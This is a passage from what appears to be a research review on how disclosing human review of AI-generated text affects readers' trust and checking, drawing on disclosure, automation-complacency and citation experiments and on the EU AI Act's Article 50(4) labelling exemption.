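Trust in a person who uses AI is different from trust in the AI's output. A student can think less of a professor who has an AI do the grading and still believe the grade. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up, attribute the loss of trust in the person to a chain of impressions: the person's way of working seems less normal, the person seems less committed to the job, and the work seems less authentically theirs. Reviewing the output only partly addresses these impressions, because a professor who checks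 the AI's grades has done some work but hasn't graded the essays.

Authenticity seems to matter most in creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. Several interventions designed to reduce this penalty failed to eliminate it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) also found a penalty for both wholly AI-written and AI-assisted communication. These results are weak evidence about factual reports, because a reviewer can't verify a poem the way an analyst can verify a growth rate.

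### What news readers ask for, and how they react

News readers say they want human review. According to The Journalist's Resource, Trusting News, a nonprofit that trains journalists, received more than 6,000 responses to surveys it ran in 2024. Of the respondents, 94% wanted newsrooms to disclose AI use, and 92% wanted to know that a human had helped vet AI-generated information.

Trusting News then worked with ten newsrooms that put AI disclosures on real stories. Its guidelines recommended that newsrooms explain what human oversight they kept, according to *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. WVXU's *People want journalists to say when they use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story, 30% said more likely, and 28% said neither.

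The survey had no comparison group that read the same stories without a disclosure. Respondents followed an invitation at the end of the disclosure and judged its effect on themselves. Some of the 42% may have been expressing a dislike of AI that had little to do with how they read the story. Lynn Walsh of Trusting News told WVXU that more specific disclosures produced less distrust, but a controlled experiment found nearly the opposite.

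For that experiment, reported in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people at a research institute to read political and lifestyle news. The researchers excluded six who missed the disclosure in at least one session and analysed the other 34. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. Then 16 people read eight articles with one-line disclosures, and 18 read eight with detailed ones. AI had made only small changes to the source text in four of the eight articles, and had written most of each of the other four.

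The one-line disclosure for the second kind was "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The detailed version listed the AI's work on story development, writing and "factual synthesis". It also said that human editors had reviewed the final version, that principles such as accountability guided the use of AI, and that readers could report errors by email. For lightly edited articles, the detailed version said that a journalist had reviewed, edited and approved all the content.

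After each article, participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was, giving a trust score of up to 15. They could also spend a token to see the article's source, and at the end of each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

| Disclosure | Trust, political articles | Trust, lifestyle articles | Articles whose source people checked | Decisions to subscribe |
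|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 9.9 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.7 | 10.2 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 10.7 | 9.2 | 46% | 28% |

Trust fell significantly only for lifestyle articles with detailed disclosures. The overall drop in subscriptions from 50% to 28% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The drop was significant for articles that AI had mostly written, where four of the 18 people subscribed. With groups this small, the result would change noticeably if two or three people had chosen differently.

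The rise in source-checking is ambiguous too. Prajod and colleagues intended it as a sign of distrust, but in interviews more people mentioned interest in the topic (22) than trust (19) as a reason for checking. Eight said they used a token because they had reached the last article. Since everyone read the articles without disclosures first, practice with the tokens could also explain some of the increase.

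### The missing comparison

The detailed disclosures in Prajod's experiment mentioned human review, but they also told people much more about what the AI had done, so the review statement may not be why trust was lower. Lifestyle articles with the detailed disclosure scored almost exactly 1 point lower on trust than those with the one-line version. That would happen if the longer description of AI use lowered trust by 1.5 points and the review statement raised it by 0.5, or if the longer description lowered it by 1 point and the review statement had no effect.

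The review statement might even have done harm by reminding people that AI text needs checking, and so might the address for reporting errors. To separate these possibilities, an experiment would need to add the review sentence to a one-line disclosure and remove it from a detailed one, keeping the other words the same.

The interviews give some reason to think that the review statement helped. When participants saw both versions, they complained that the one-line disclosure didn't assure them that a human had approved the article, and 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed version. But readers of real news rarely compare disclosures. Participants also thought that people would skip the longer text, much as they accept website cookies without reading the terms.

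The other studies have different gaps:

| Study | What the person did, according to the label | Compared with an AI-only label? |
|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues | Worked with the AI; revised and supplemented its answers | Yes, with no detectable benefit |
| Shekar and colleagues | Gave the answers, with AI assistance | Yes, but with about 33 people per label |
| Schilke and Reimann | Reviewed the AI's output | Trust fell compared with no disclosure; the benefit over an AI-only label is unclear |
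| Prajod and colleagues | Reviewed, and sometimes edited, the article | Yes, but the description of AI use also changed |

Reis and colleagues come closest to the right comparison, and their result is the best reason to doubt that a general mention of a human reviewer increases readers' trust much.

### When a human role removes the penalty

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, asked about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain to rate ten headlines for accuracy and say how willing they would be to share them. An "AI-generated" label lowered the ratings by about 0.1 points on six-point scales, compared with no label.

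Some participants also received a definition of "AI-generated". When it meant that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the loss was about the same as with no definition. The researchers detected no loss when it meant that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources for an AI's first draft, or that a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished it.

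People who saw the bare label therefore seem to have assumed that no human was involved, an idea few people like. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI.

This is better evidence than Prajod's about the value of a human role, because the headlines and labels were the same and only the definition changed. But none of the definitions included a review of the finished text. In the first-draft version, the journalist makes decisions before the AI starts writing. Participants may have inferred from the phrase "first draft" that somebody revised the text. The effect on trust was also tiny, about 2% of the scale.

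A human role helped here but not in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, perhaps because headlines are less personal than medical advice. It may also matter that Altay and Gilardi's journalist was in charge of the work, while the doctor mostly corrected it. Altay and Gilardi also asked participants a question about the definition and then repeated it, so it would have been hard to miss.

### When there is no penalty to remove

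Some experiments find no loss of trust from AI labels. In preliminary results from 997 people, neither an AI byline nor a joint AI–human byline significantly changed how credible, readable or useful people found an article, compared with a human byline (Long, 2025, *Perceptions of AI-generated news*). But readers judged both the article and its source less credible when they learned afterwards that AI use had been hidden. Ober similarly reports that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed someone's use of AI. A consultancy that leaves AI off a report's cover to avoid losing trust therefore risks losing more if readers find out later.

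In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured whether people changed their minds. They showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed the rest no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

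The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Among people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed an AI wrote the message, and among those shown the human label, 89.3% believed a person did. The AI label reduced the gain in support by only about 1 point compared with the human label (95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 0.8), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the AI label and no label was close to zero. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate people judged the message to be or whether they would share it.

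Among the participants who believed their label, the gap between AI and human authorship was somewhat larger (1.8 points) and close to statistically significant, so a small penalty may exist. The researchers had also chosen policies on which few people hold firm views, and described the AI as an expert. But if an AI label barely changes how persuasive a message is, mentioning a reviewer can't restore much persuasiveness. It could still make a message more persuasive than an unlabelled one, but Gallegos and colleagues didn't test this.

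When the message had no label, 31% of participants thought an AI had written it, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. An AI label would therefore not have surprised nearly a third of readers, and a review statement might have been the only new information for them. This share will probably grow as more people come to expect AI in ordinary writing.

A label can also fail because readers don't notice it. Hedrih's *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* describes a German experiment in which 774 people read a short text on nutrition. A note that ChatGPT had written it made no significant difference to their ratings, but 59% of those who received the note later said that the text had given no source. A nutritional scientist had checked every text for accuracy, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

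The experiments that found penalties mostly made sure that people read the label. Reis and colleagues excluded the 9.4% of participants in their second study who named the wrong source afterwards, and Prajod and colleagues told people to read the disclosure first. The average effect is likely to be smaller in everyday use, where some readers miss the label. If a review label raised trust by 10 points among readers who noticed it, but only 40% did, the average gain would be 4 points. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 24% of people across nine countries remembered seeing an AI label on any content in the past week.

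### Which outputs gain trust, and which reviewers earn it

A rise in trust is good only if the output deserves it. In an earlier study with nearly 2,000 Americans, Altay and Gilardi found that AI labels lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so the labels didn't make readers better at telling the two apart. A review label that cancelled this scepticism would presumably raise belief in false headlines as well as true ones.

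Shekar and colleagues' results may be more encouraging. The "Doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers but had no detectable effect on trust in the inaccurate ones. People may have combined the label with their own impression of the answer. But the study had so few participants that the label could have had the same effect on both kinds of answer and reached significance for only one.

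The reviewers in these experiments are a licensed doctor, a journalist, editors or "a human". None of the comparisons described here varies only the reviewer's identity or independence. The manager would have good reason to care about independence, because an analyst who works out the growth rate before opening the draft is much more likely to catch the false 12% than one who reads the draft first.

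An experiment could test whether readers share this concern by labeling some copies of a report "reviewed by an analyst at the firm that wrote it" and others "reviewed by an outside analyst who calculated the key figures separately." If half the copies with each label contained a planted error, the researchers could see whether the second label leads readers to act more often on only the correct copies or on all copies.

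## Do readers check less once someone else has checked?

Sometimes they do, but most of the evidence isn't about reviewed AI text. People who inspect something after a reliable partner seem to overlook more defects than people who inspect alone, even when they look for just as long. Links and citations make people trust AI answers slightly more, but haven't been shown to make them check less.

### Why a second checker may ease off

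Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. It tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when a partner is doing well, and when one person's work duplicates another's, according to the research that Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) summarise in *Lean back or lean in?*

Some of this applies to the manager reading the warehouse report. The analyst has a good reputation, and checking the growth rate again would duplicate the analyst's work. But a ten-year lease is important and the manager has to sign it, which should discourage loafing.

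Cymek and Manzey (2022) found social loafing among people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second person checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. This is understandable because the extra checks rarely found anything, but their purpose was to catch the first person's rare mistakes.

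### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested whether the same thing happens when a machine checks first. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and the students moved a small window over them to bring one part at a time into focus. This let the researchers record how much of each board the students uncovered and how long they took.

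About half the students worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had apparently marked the defects in red, and had to find any it had missed. The robot's inspection was staged, so the researchers could choose its mistakes. It marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks of 80 boards, then missed five of the 24 in the last block.

Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects (66%), while students working alone found 4.23 (85%). Students with the robot therefore missed more than twice as many defects on average.

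This result is fairly fragile because it depends on five defects and 42 people. The reported p-value of 0.029 also appears to come from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

The students seemed to be making an effort. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, took similar amounts of time, and said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. The formal comparisons of time and area left out the last block, where the robot made its mistakes, but the researchers describe similar search times there too.

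Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the window but paid less attention to what it showed. They cite a study by Sarter and colleagues (2007) in which most pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. The circuit-board experiment didn't measure attention, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Another possible explanation is that people get worse at spotting things they almost never see. The students working alone had defects to find on about a quarter of the boards, while those with the robot had searched 240 boards that had no unmarked defects. A third group, working alone on boards with very few defects, could help separate this explanation from social loafing. Either way, a very good analyst would leave the manager with little practice at finding errors.

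A student with the robot still did better than a student alone. In the last block, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and the students added 3.3, so together they found about 93%, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole experiment. If the students with the robot had caught as many of its misses as the students working alone did, the combined figure would have been 97%. Their lower catch rate reduced the improvement over working alone by about a quarter.

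Something similar may happen when people share responsibility for AI output. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) studied students' use of language models in programming assignments. Among those who used a model, the share who tested the AI's code fell from 59.5% on individual assignments to 20.5% on team projects. The share who didn't check it at all rose from 3.7% to 8.1%, so most of the change was a shift from running tests to other kinds of checking. Social loafing would explain this, but team projects may also have been harder to test.

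### Signs that an answer has support

A link or citation can make an answer seem verified, even though it only shows the reader where to look. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans nine answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, but some groups saw additions to it. The researchers recorded how much participants said they trusted each answer and how long they spent on the page.

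| Addition to the answer | Change in trust (seven-point scale) | Change in time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +5.9 seconds |
| Colours showing which statements a search supported | −0.16 | −5.1 seconds |
| Percentage of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 (possibly chance) | −1.7 seconds (possibly chance) |

Links raised trust by only about 1.5% of the scale. In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one, with no detectable effect. The other links in those answers were sound, so participants could easily have missed the bad one. The result therefore doesn't show how they would react to an answer whose links were all false.

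One answer was already wrong without being altered. When asked how governments fight inflation, Google's AI had included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Adding the links still raised trust in that answer.

Participants with links spent more time on each answer and clicked about one extra time for every three answers. This is some evidence against the idea that links make people check less. But participants without links had nothing to click, so the comparison can't show whether links replace other kinds of checking, such as a separate web search.

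The colours are more like a reviewer's verdict. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. People spent less time on the coloured answers but also trusted them less, so a reader who spends less time on a text isn't necessarily relying on it more. Some may have dismissed an answer because they saw orange. Every coloured answer contained some orange, so nobody saw the equivalent of a report that had passed review.

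People trusted an answer more when most other users had supposedly found such answers helpful, but the time they spent did not detectably change. Trust was 0.21 points higher when the supposed share of users was between 65% and 95% than when it was between 5% and 35%.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Some participants received citations drawn at random from other people's questions. The researchers conclude that even these raised trust, but their estimated gain over no citations was only about 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance.

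The citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over one showed its web address. Ding and colleagues counted this as checking, although it didn't show the page itself. Participants hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. They may have checked because they already distrusted the answer, or they may have trusted it less because the address disappointed them. The study can't separate the two explanations. Participants who came across an irrelevant address didn't become detectably less trusting of later answers.

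More citations didn't discourage checking. During the experiment, 58% of the people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw one. Some of this difference may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single number.

### Searching after seeing an answer

Readers who check may still miss the error. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. A button on the page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

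How often people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. Participants who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to consult outside sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a poor substitute for an independent check.

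Visiting more ordinary web pages didn't predict more correct answers. Yazan and colleagues think people anchored on the chatbot's answer, meaning they started from it and accepted one page that agreed as enough confirmation. This is an interpretation, because the study had no comparison group that didn't see the chatbot's answer first.

The choice of wrong answers may explain some of the result. The researchers took them from common misleading search results, so a web search could turn up the same mistake. For example, the chatbot sometimes said that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. Bottlenose dolphins had done so five years earlier, but the elephant study became more famous, and many sources wrongly say elephants were first. A participant who found one of those sources was in the same position as the analyst who checks the 12% against the faulty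 industry database.

People who tended to consult other AI tools got more answers right. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted these tools more than usual, so the tools may not be the reason.

### How far this applies to reviewed text

A robot's marks and a citation differ from a reviewer's verdict, so these results are only indirect evidence about reviewed AI text. The students had seen the robot mark all 72 defects, whereas a manager who reads "reviewed by a senior analyst" may know nothing about the analyst's record and so has less reason to relax their own checking. But a review label could reduce checking even if citations don't, because it gives the reader only a conclusion, without a source to check.

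A direct test would give people the same AI text, tell only some of them that a person had reviewed it, and measure how well they checked it. In the news experiment by Prajod and colleagues, people opened sources no less often when a detailed disclosure mentioned human review, but that disclosure also changed other things. Lijo's AI reviewer checked far less when told that drafts were almost always right, but people may respond differently.

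### When colleagues pass on unchecked work

Office workers often receive AI-drafted text without knowing whether the sender has read it. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft employees what they considered good and bad practice when a colleague sent them work done with AI. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 64% said the sender should read or verify the work before sending it.

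In the same survey, 187 people (19%) complained that senders who skipped this step left the recipient to do it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) calls such skipped checking "verification debt" and describes how authors of scientific papers pass it on to peer reviewers. If those reviewers also hand the job to an AI, an expert may never adequately check the work.

Recipients who don't know what the sender checked look for signs of human attention. In the Microsoft survey, 149 people (15%) mentioned unreviewed output or signs such as stock phrases and long dashes. One said that after receiving obviously unreviewed work, they would be "on guard for any future work from that person".

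Such signs may reveal carelessness, but they are weak evidence about accuracy, because a sender can polish the wording without checking the figures, or the reverse. One respondent complained about polished drafts whose confident tone hid that nobody had checked the details. Knowing what the sender had checked would help more, and 48 respondents asked for this information.

A few respondents (14) resented notes asking them to verify AI-generated content. Such a note is roughly the opposite of a review label, because it warns readers that nobody may have checked the work. It gives readers a good reason to check, but these respondents saw it as a way for senders to pass on checking they should have done themselves. Some also refused to count a second AI pass as a review, especially if they could have run it themselves.

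In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about reviewing software changes, respondents reported using about as many kinds of checks for AI-written changes as for human-written ones. But they relied less on trust and explanations when an AI wrote the change, and only 50.0% would ask for clarification, compared with 70.9% for human-written changes. Some said they would reject an AI-written change until a person explained it. These are self-reports, which may differ from what people actually do.

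The Microsoft survey mostly describes people who have to check more because they think the sender didn't. It doesn't show that they would check less if they knew the sender had. It does suggest that two people can each leave the checking to the other, which the robot experiment couldn't capture because the robot's performance was fixed. An analyst might skim a report because they expect the manager to read it closely, while the manager skips the appendix because they assume the analyst has reviewed it.

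### When checking less is sensible

Two people who both check less carefully because they count on each other can still catch more errors than one careful person. Suppose a person catches 85% of errors when working alone and 66% when counting on someone else, as in the robot experiment. If their misses are independent, two careful checkers together miss about 2% of errors, compared with 5% if one is less careful and 12% if both are. A single careful checker misses 15%. The pair would do worse than the single checker only if each caught fewer than about 61% of errors, or if they tended to miss the same ones.

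Whether a reader should check less depends on how many errors remain and how much harm they would do, as in the checking rule described earlier. Yazan and colleagues cite two studies in which people using AI checked less, with different results. Kaiser and colleagues (2025) asked people to find the best of several options using either ChatGPT or Google. Those with ChatGPT visited fewer websites and did no worse. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people who answered medical questions with an AI's help also checked less, but they did worse than people without it. Counting the pages people opened therefore wouldn't show whether checking less was sensible or harmful.

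The students who worked with the robot searched for as long as the others but found fewer of the defects. A manager who would read the appendix with that little attention might as well skip it and spend the hour on something the analyst didn't review, such as the terms of the lease.

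## Does human review make an AI label unnecessary?

Under European Union law, human review often makes a label unnecessary. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have had to label it, unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. But review doesn't change who or what wrote the text. Without a label, readers can't tell whether a person wrote it or only reviewed what an AI wrote, and they may assume more checking than took place.

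### What the law covers

The rule, in Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, applies to the organisation that uses the AI system, such as a newspaper, not the company that built it. The same article requires labels on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that would falsely seem authentic, even if a person has reviewed them. A large company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

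The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, set out how the EU's executive interprets the rule. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the Commission's view, a text is published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment and economic developments that people may want to debate. The rule covers a newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council's decision, and an AI-generated storm warning. It doesn't cover novels, most advertising or a consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law.

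The warehouse report needs no AI label because only the client reads it. But suppose the retail company is listed on the stock exchange and publishes an AI-written report for investors on its website. The report repeats the claim that demand in the new region is growing by 12% a year. The Commission includes such investor information among the texts that need a label unless the exemption applies.

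### What counts as human review

The Commission defines human review as "the deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control, which the law accepts as an alternative, means a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance.

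Correcting spelling and grammar doesn't qualify for the exemption. Neither does automated review, merely having an editorial policy, or a quick approval by someone who hasn't engaged with the content. If an employee deferred to the AI and approved the investor report without reading it, the company would not be exempt, even if the approval was recorded.

The exemption also lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor signs off. A company that reviewed its investor report and then had an AI rewrite it for the website would have to label the new version or, presumably, review it again. This is a sensible precaution, since an AI can introduce an error while shortening a correct text.

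The Commission gives examples on both sides. These qualify, provided that someone also holds editorial responsibility:

- an AI-generated summary in a newspaper, under the control of its editor-in-chief
- an academic blog that AI has altered and colleagues have peer-reviewed internally
- an AI-generated public safety warning that an official approves before release
- an AI-generated sustainability report on a listed company's website, reviewed by professionals in relevant jobs, such as compliance
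- an AI-supported translation that a person has reviewed

The Commission says a website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate review doesn't qualify for the labelling exemption. The same is true if a second AI reviews and edits the articles and a person only checks the grammar. The Commission also excludes a self-published AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed.

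These conditions require competence and attention to substance, but they don't require the reviewer to be separate from the publisher. The compliance staff who review the sustainability report work for the company whose record it describes, so they are not independent of that company's interests. The conditions also allow the reviewer to read the AI's draft first, and the definition doesn't clearly bar the person who prompted the AI from being the reviewer, if that person knows the subject.

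Fact-checking offers some protection against shared errors, but only if the reviewer uses a different source from the AI. An employee could compare the 12% in the investor report with the consultancy's report, find that they match, and reasonably believe they had fact-checked it. The Commission doesn't say how many claims a reviewer has to check or how long a review should take.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The Commission says the publisher should disclose the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or function, and can do this in a website's terms and conditions. An AI label hidden there would not be clear enough, because people often don't read such terms. Readers are therefore unlikely to see the information that replaces the label.

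### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Six independent experts led the drafting. The law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July and that the European AI Board endorsed that assessment the next day. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July.

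Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures to qualify for the labelling exemption, as Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Other signatories who want the exemption need an internal policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility and outlines the procedures and staff that ensure adequate review. They must also publish contact details for that person, company or function.

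Signatories of the Code don't have to document the review of any particular text. This spares them a lot of paperwork, but it makes a skipped review hard to detect. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and a company could have an excellent policy and a list of qualified reviewers even if none of them had opened its investor report. That would break the law, since a policy alone isn't a review, but the company would still have all the records the Code requires.

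### The case for the exemption

An AI label warns readers that perhaps nobody has vouched for a text. Once a competent person has checked the text and a publisher takes responsibility for it, readers are in much the same position as with any other article. Newspapers don't usually list the databases and translation software behind a story, but the publisher still has to correct wrong figures.

Labels can also mislead readers about reviewed work. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) cites headline experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which people took "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved. Readers who assumed this about a carefully reviewed article would be wrong, and they could find an accurate text less credible as a result. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a probability sample of UK adults, found that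 labels lowered perceived accuracy but had few wider effects.

The exemption may also improve the text. If publishers expect a label to put readers off, they have a reason to pay for a review that avoids it. A rule that required the label even on reviewed text would remove that reason. But publishers could also avoid the label by falsely claiming to have reviewed the text, so the exemption works well only if regulators can detect false claims.

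### The case against it

According to the Code, a label is meant to tell people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. On that view, the exemption for human-reviewed text is odd, because a review can make a text more trustworthy but doesn't change its origin.

Whether human review makes a label unnecessary depends on why readers want to know about AI use. Some may treat AI authorship only as a sign that a text could be wrong, and a good review addresses that concern. Others care about the origin itself. Kusters and colleagues cite research in which readers wanted to know about AI involvement regardless of whether it affected how accurate they thought a text was. In the experiment by Prajod and colleagues, 12 of the 34 participants mentioned AI involvement as a reason for not subscribing. One saw no point in subscribing to an outlet that makes most of its content with AI,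 because "then I can just get the news myself". Telling that person that an editor had checked the articles might not change their mind.

Prajod's position paper, *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?*, argues that readers don't share the legal assumption that human oversight makes disclosure unnecessary. The main evidence is that 24 of the 34 participants wanted governments to regulate AI disclosure in news. This is suggestive, but the participants came from around one research institute, and the question as reported was about disclosure in general, so someone could answer yes and still accept an exemption for reviewed articles. Five participants also doubted that governments could enforce such rules, because AI text is getting harder to detect.

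Another objection is that competent reviewers miss errors. The doctors who let through two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted messages had the relevant knowledge, and their task was to edit the drafts. Without a label, readers of a reviewed text get no warning about any errors that remain. An AI label wouldn't identify those errors, but it might prompt readers to look for them.

### What readers infer from a missing label

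Labelling some texts can change what people believe about the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied warnings on false news headlines. The effect is that people become more likely to believe headlines without a warning, because some readers assume that fact-checkers have cleared them.

Such a change can be rational. Suppose 50 of 100 headlines are false, and fact-checkers who never make mistakes have time to check half of the true headlines and half of the false ones. They put warnings on the 25 false headlines they find. Of the 75 headlines without a warning, 50 are true, so the chance that one of them is true has risen from 50% to 67%. If the checkers also mark the 25 true headlines they have verified, half of the 50 unmarked headlines are true, and the chance is back to 50%.

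Pennycook and colleagues first showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the 12 false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, participants rated false headlines 0.187 on average with a warning and 0.220 when no headlines had warnings. When only some false headlines had warnings, the false headlines without one averaged 0.229. That increase of about 0.01 from 0.220 is tiny, though statistically significant. Ratings of true headlines without a warning rose by about as much.

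In the second experiment, which used more noticeable tags, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Each person saw 16 false headlines and 16 true ones, and learned that fact-checkers had examined 75% of them.

| Tags in use | False, tagged "FALSE" | False, no tag | True, no tag | True, tagged "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.8% | 40.9% | – |
| "FALSE" only | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% | – |
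| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 13.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had tags, people became more willing to share the untagged false ones. Afterwards, 38.3% said they thought untagged headlines had passed a check, although the instructions had explained that some were simply unchecked. Adding "TRUE" tags cut that figure to 16.0% and removed the effect on sharing, but it also made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

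An AI label doesn't mean that a text is false, so it may affect how readers judge unlabelled text less than these warnings did. But Article 50(4) creates a similar ambiguity. An unlabelled article may have been written by a person, by an AI with a human reviewer, or by an AI whose user ignored the law. A reader could wrongly conclude that a person wrote it, that somebody checked it, or both.

Suppose a news site publishes 100 articles. People wrote 40 and an AI wrote 60, and editors reviewed half of the AI's articles. If the site labels only the unreviewed AI articles, as the law allows, 30 articles carry a label and 70 don't. A reader who assumes people wrote all the unlabeled articles is wrong about 30 of the 70, or 43%.

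Explaining the law to the public might not solve this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that the implied truth effect persists even after people have the labelling policy explained to them. It also cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. Readers of a partly labelled news site would also believe they were seeing a mix, which gives publishers another reason to want the exemption.

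Publishers seldom disclose their use of AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an AI detector on 186,000 online articles from the summer of 2025 and found that about 9% were partly or wholly AI-generated. They then read 200 of the flagged articles, and only seven disclosed any AI use. They found no public AI policy on the newspaper's website for 186 of the 200.

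Articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinated claims than articles the detector classed as human-written. The audit couldn't show how carefully editors had reviewed the articles, and the two groups may have covered different topics. Still, publication by a newspaper evidently didn't guarantee that someone had caught the errors.

### What a useful review label would contain

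A publisher could briefly describe the review to readers instead of using only an AI label or no label. On the investor report, the description might read: "An AI wrote the first draft. Two of our finance staff checked 20 of its 50 figures against original records and corrected two. They did not check the other 30, including the construction costs."

| What the label gives | How a reader could use it |
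|---|---|
| Who reviewed the text | Judge whether the reviewers know the subject and whether they have a stake in the result |
| What they checked, and against which source | See which claims the review covers, and whether the reviewers could have repeated the AI's mistake |
| What they found | Estimate how reliable the original draft was |
| What they left unchecked | Decide where to spend time checking |

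The list of unchecked items is probably the most useful part and the one publishers are least likely to offer. Reviewers catch no errors in those items. If they found two errors in 20 figures and the 30 unchecked figures were equally unreliable, those 30 would contain about three errors. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two errors and the reviewers may have picked the most doubtful figures first. An investor who saw the list would at least know to ask about the construction costs.

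The number of corrections is harder to interpret. Finding no errors could mean that the draft was good or that the reviewers barely looked, so the number helps only alongside an account of what they did. Readers may also trust a report less after learning that reviewers corrected two errors in it, even though the corrections improved it. A publisher who expects that reaction will prefer to leave out the number and say only "reviewed by our experts".

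EU law doesn't require any of this information. A publisher has to provide contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, even if someone else reviewed the text. The Code allows signatories to record more about the nature of a review, so a company could write such a label today, but this is optional. The disclosure experiments described earlier didn't test these details separately, so they are weak evidence about how readers would respond to an account of what the reviewers checked.

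### Designs that readers proposed

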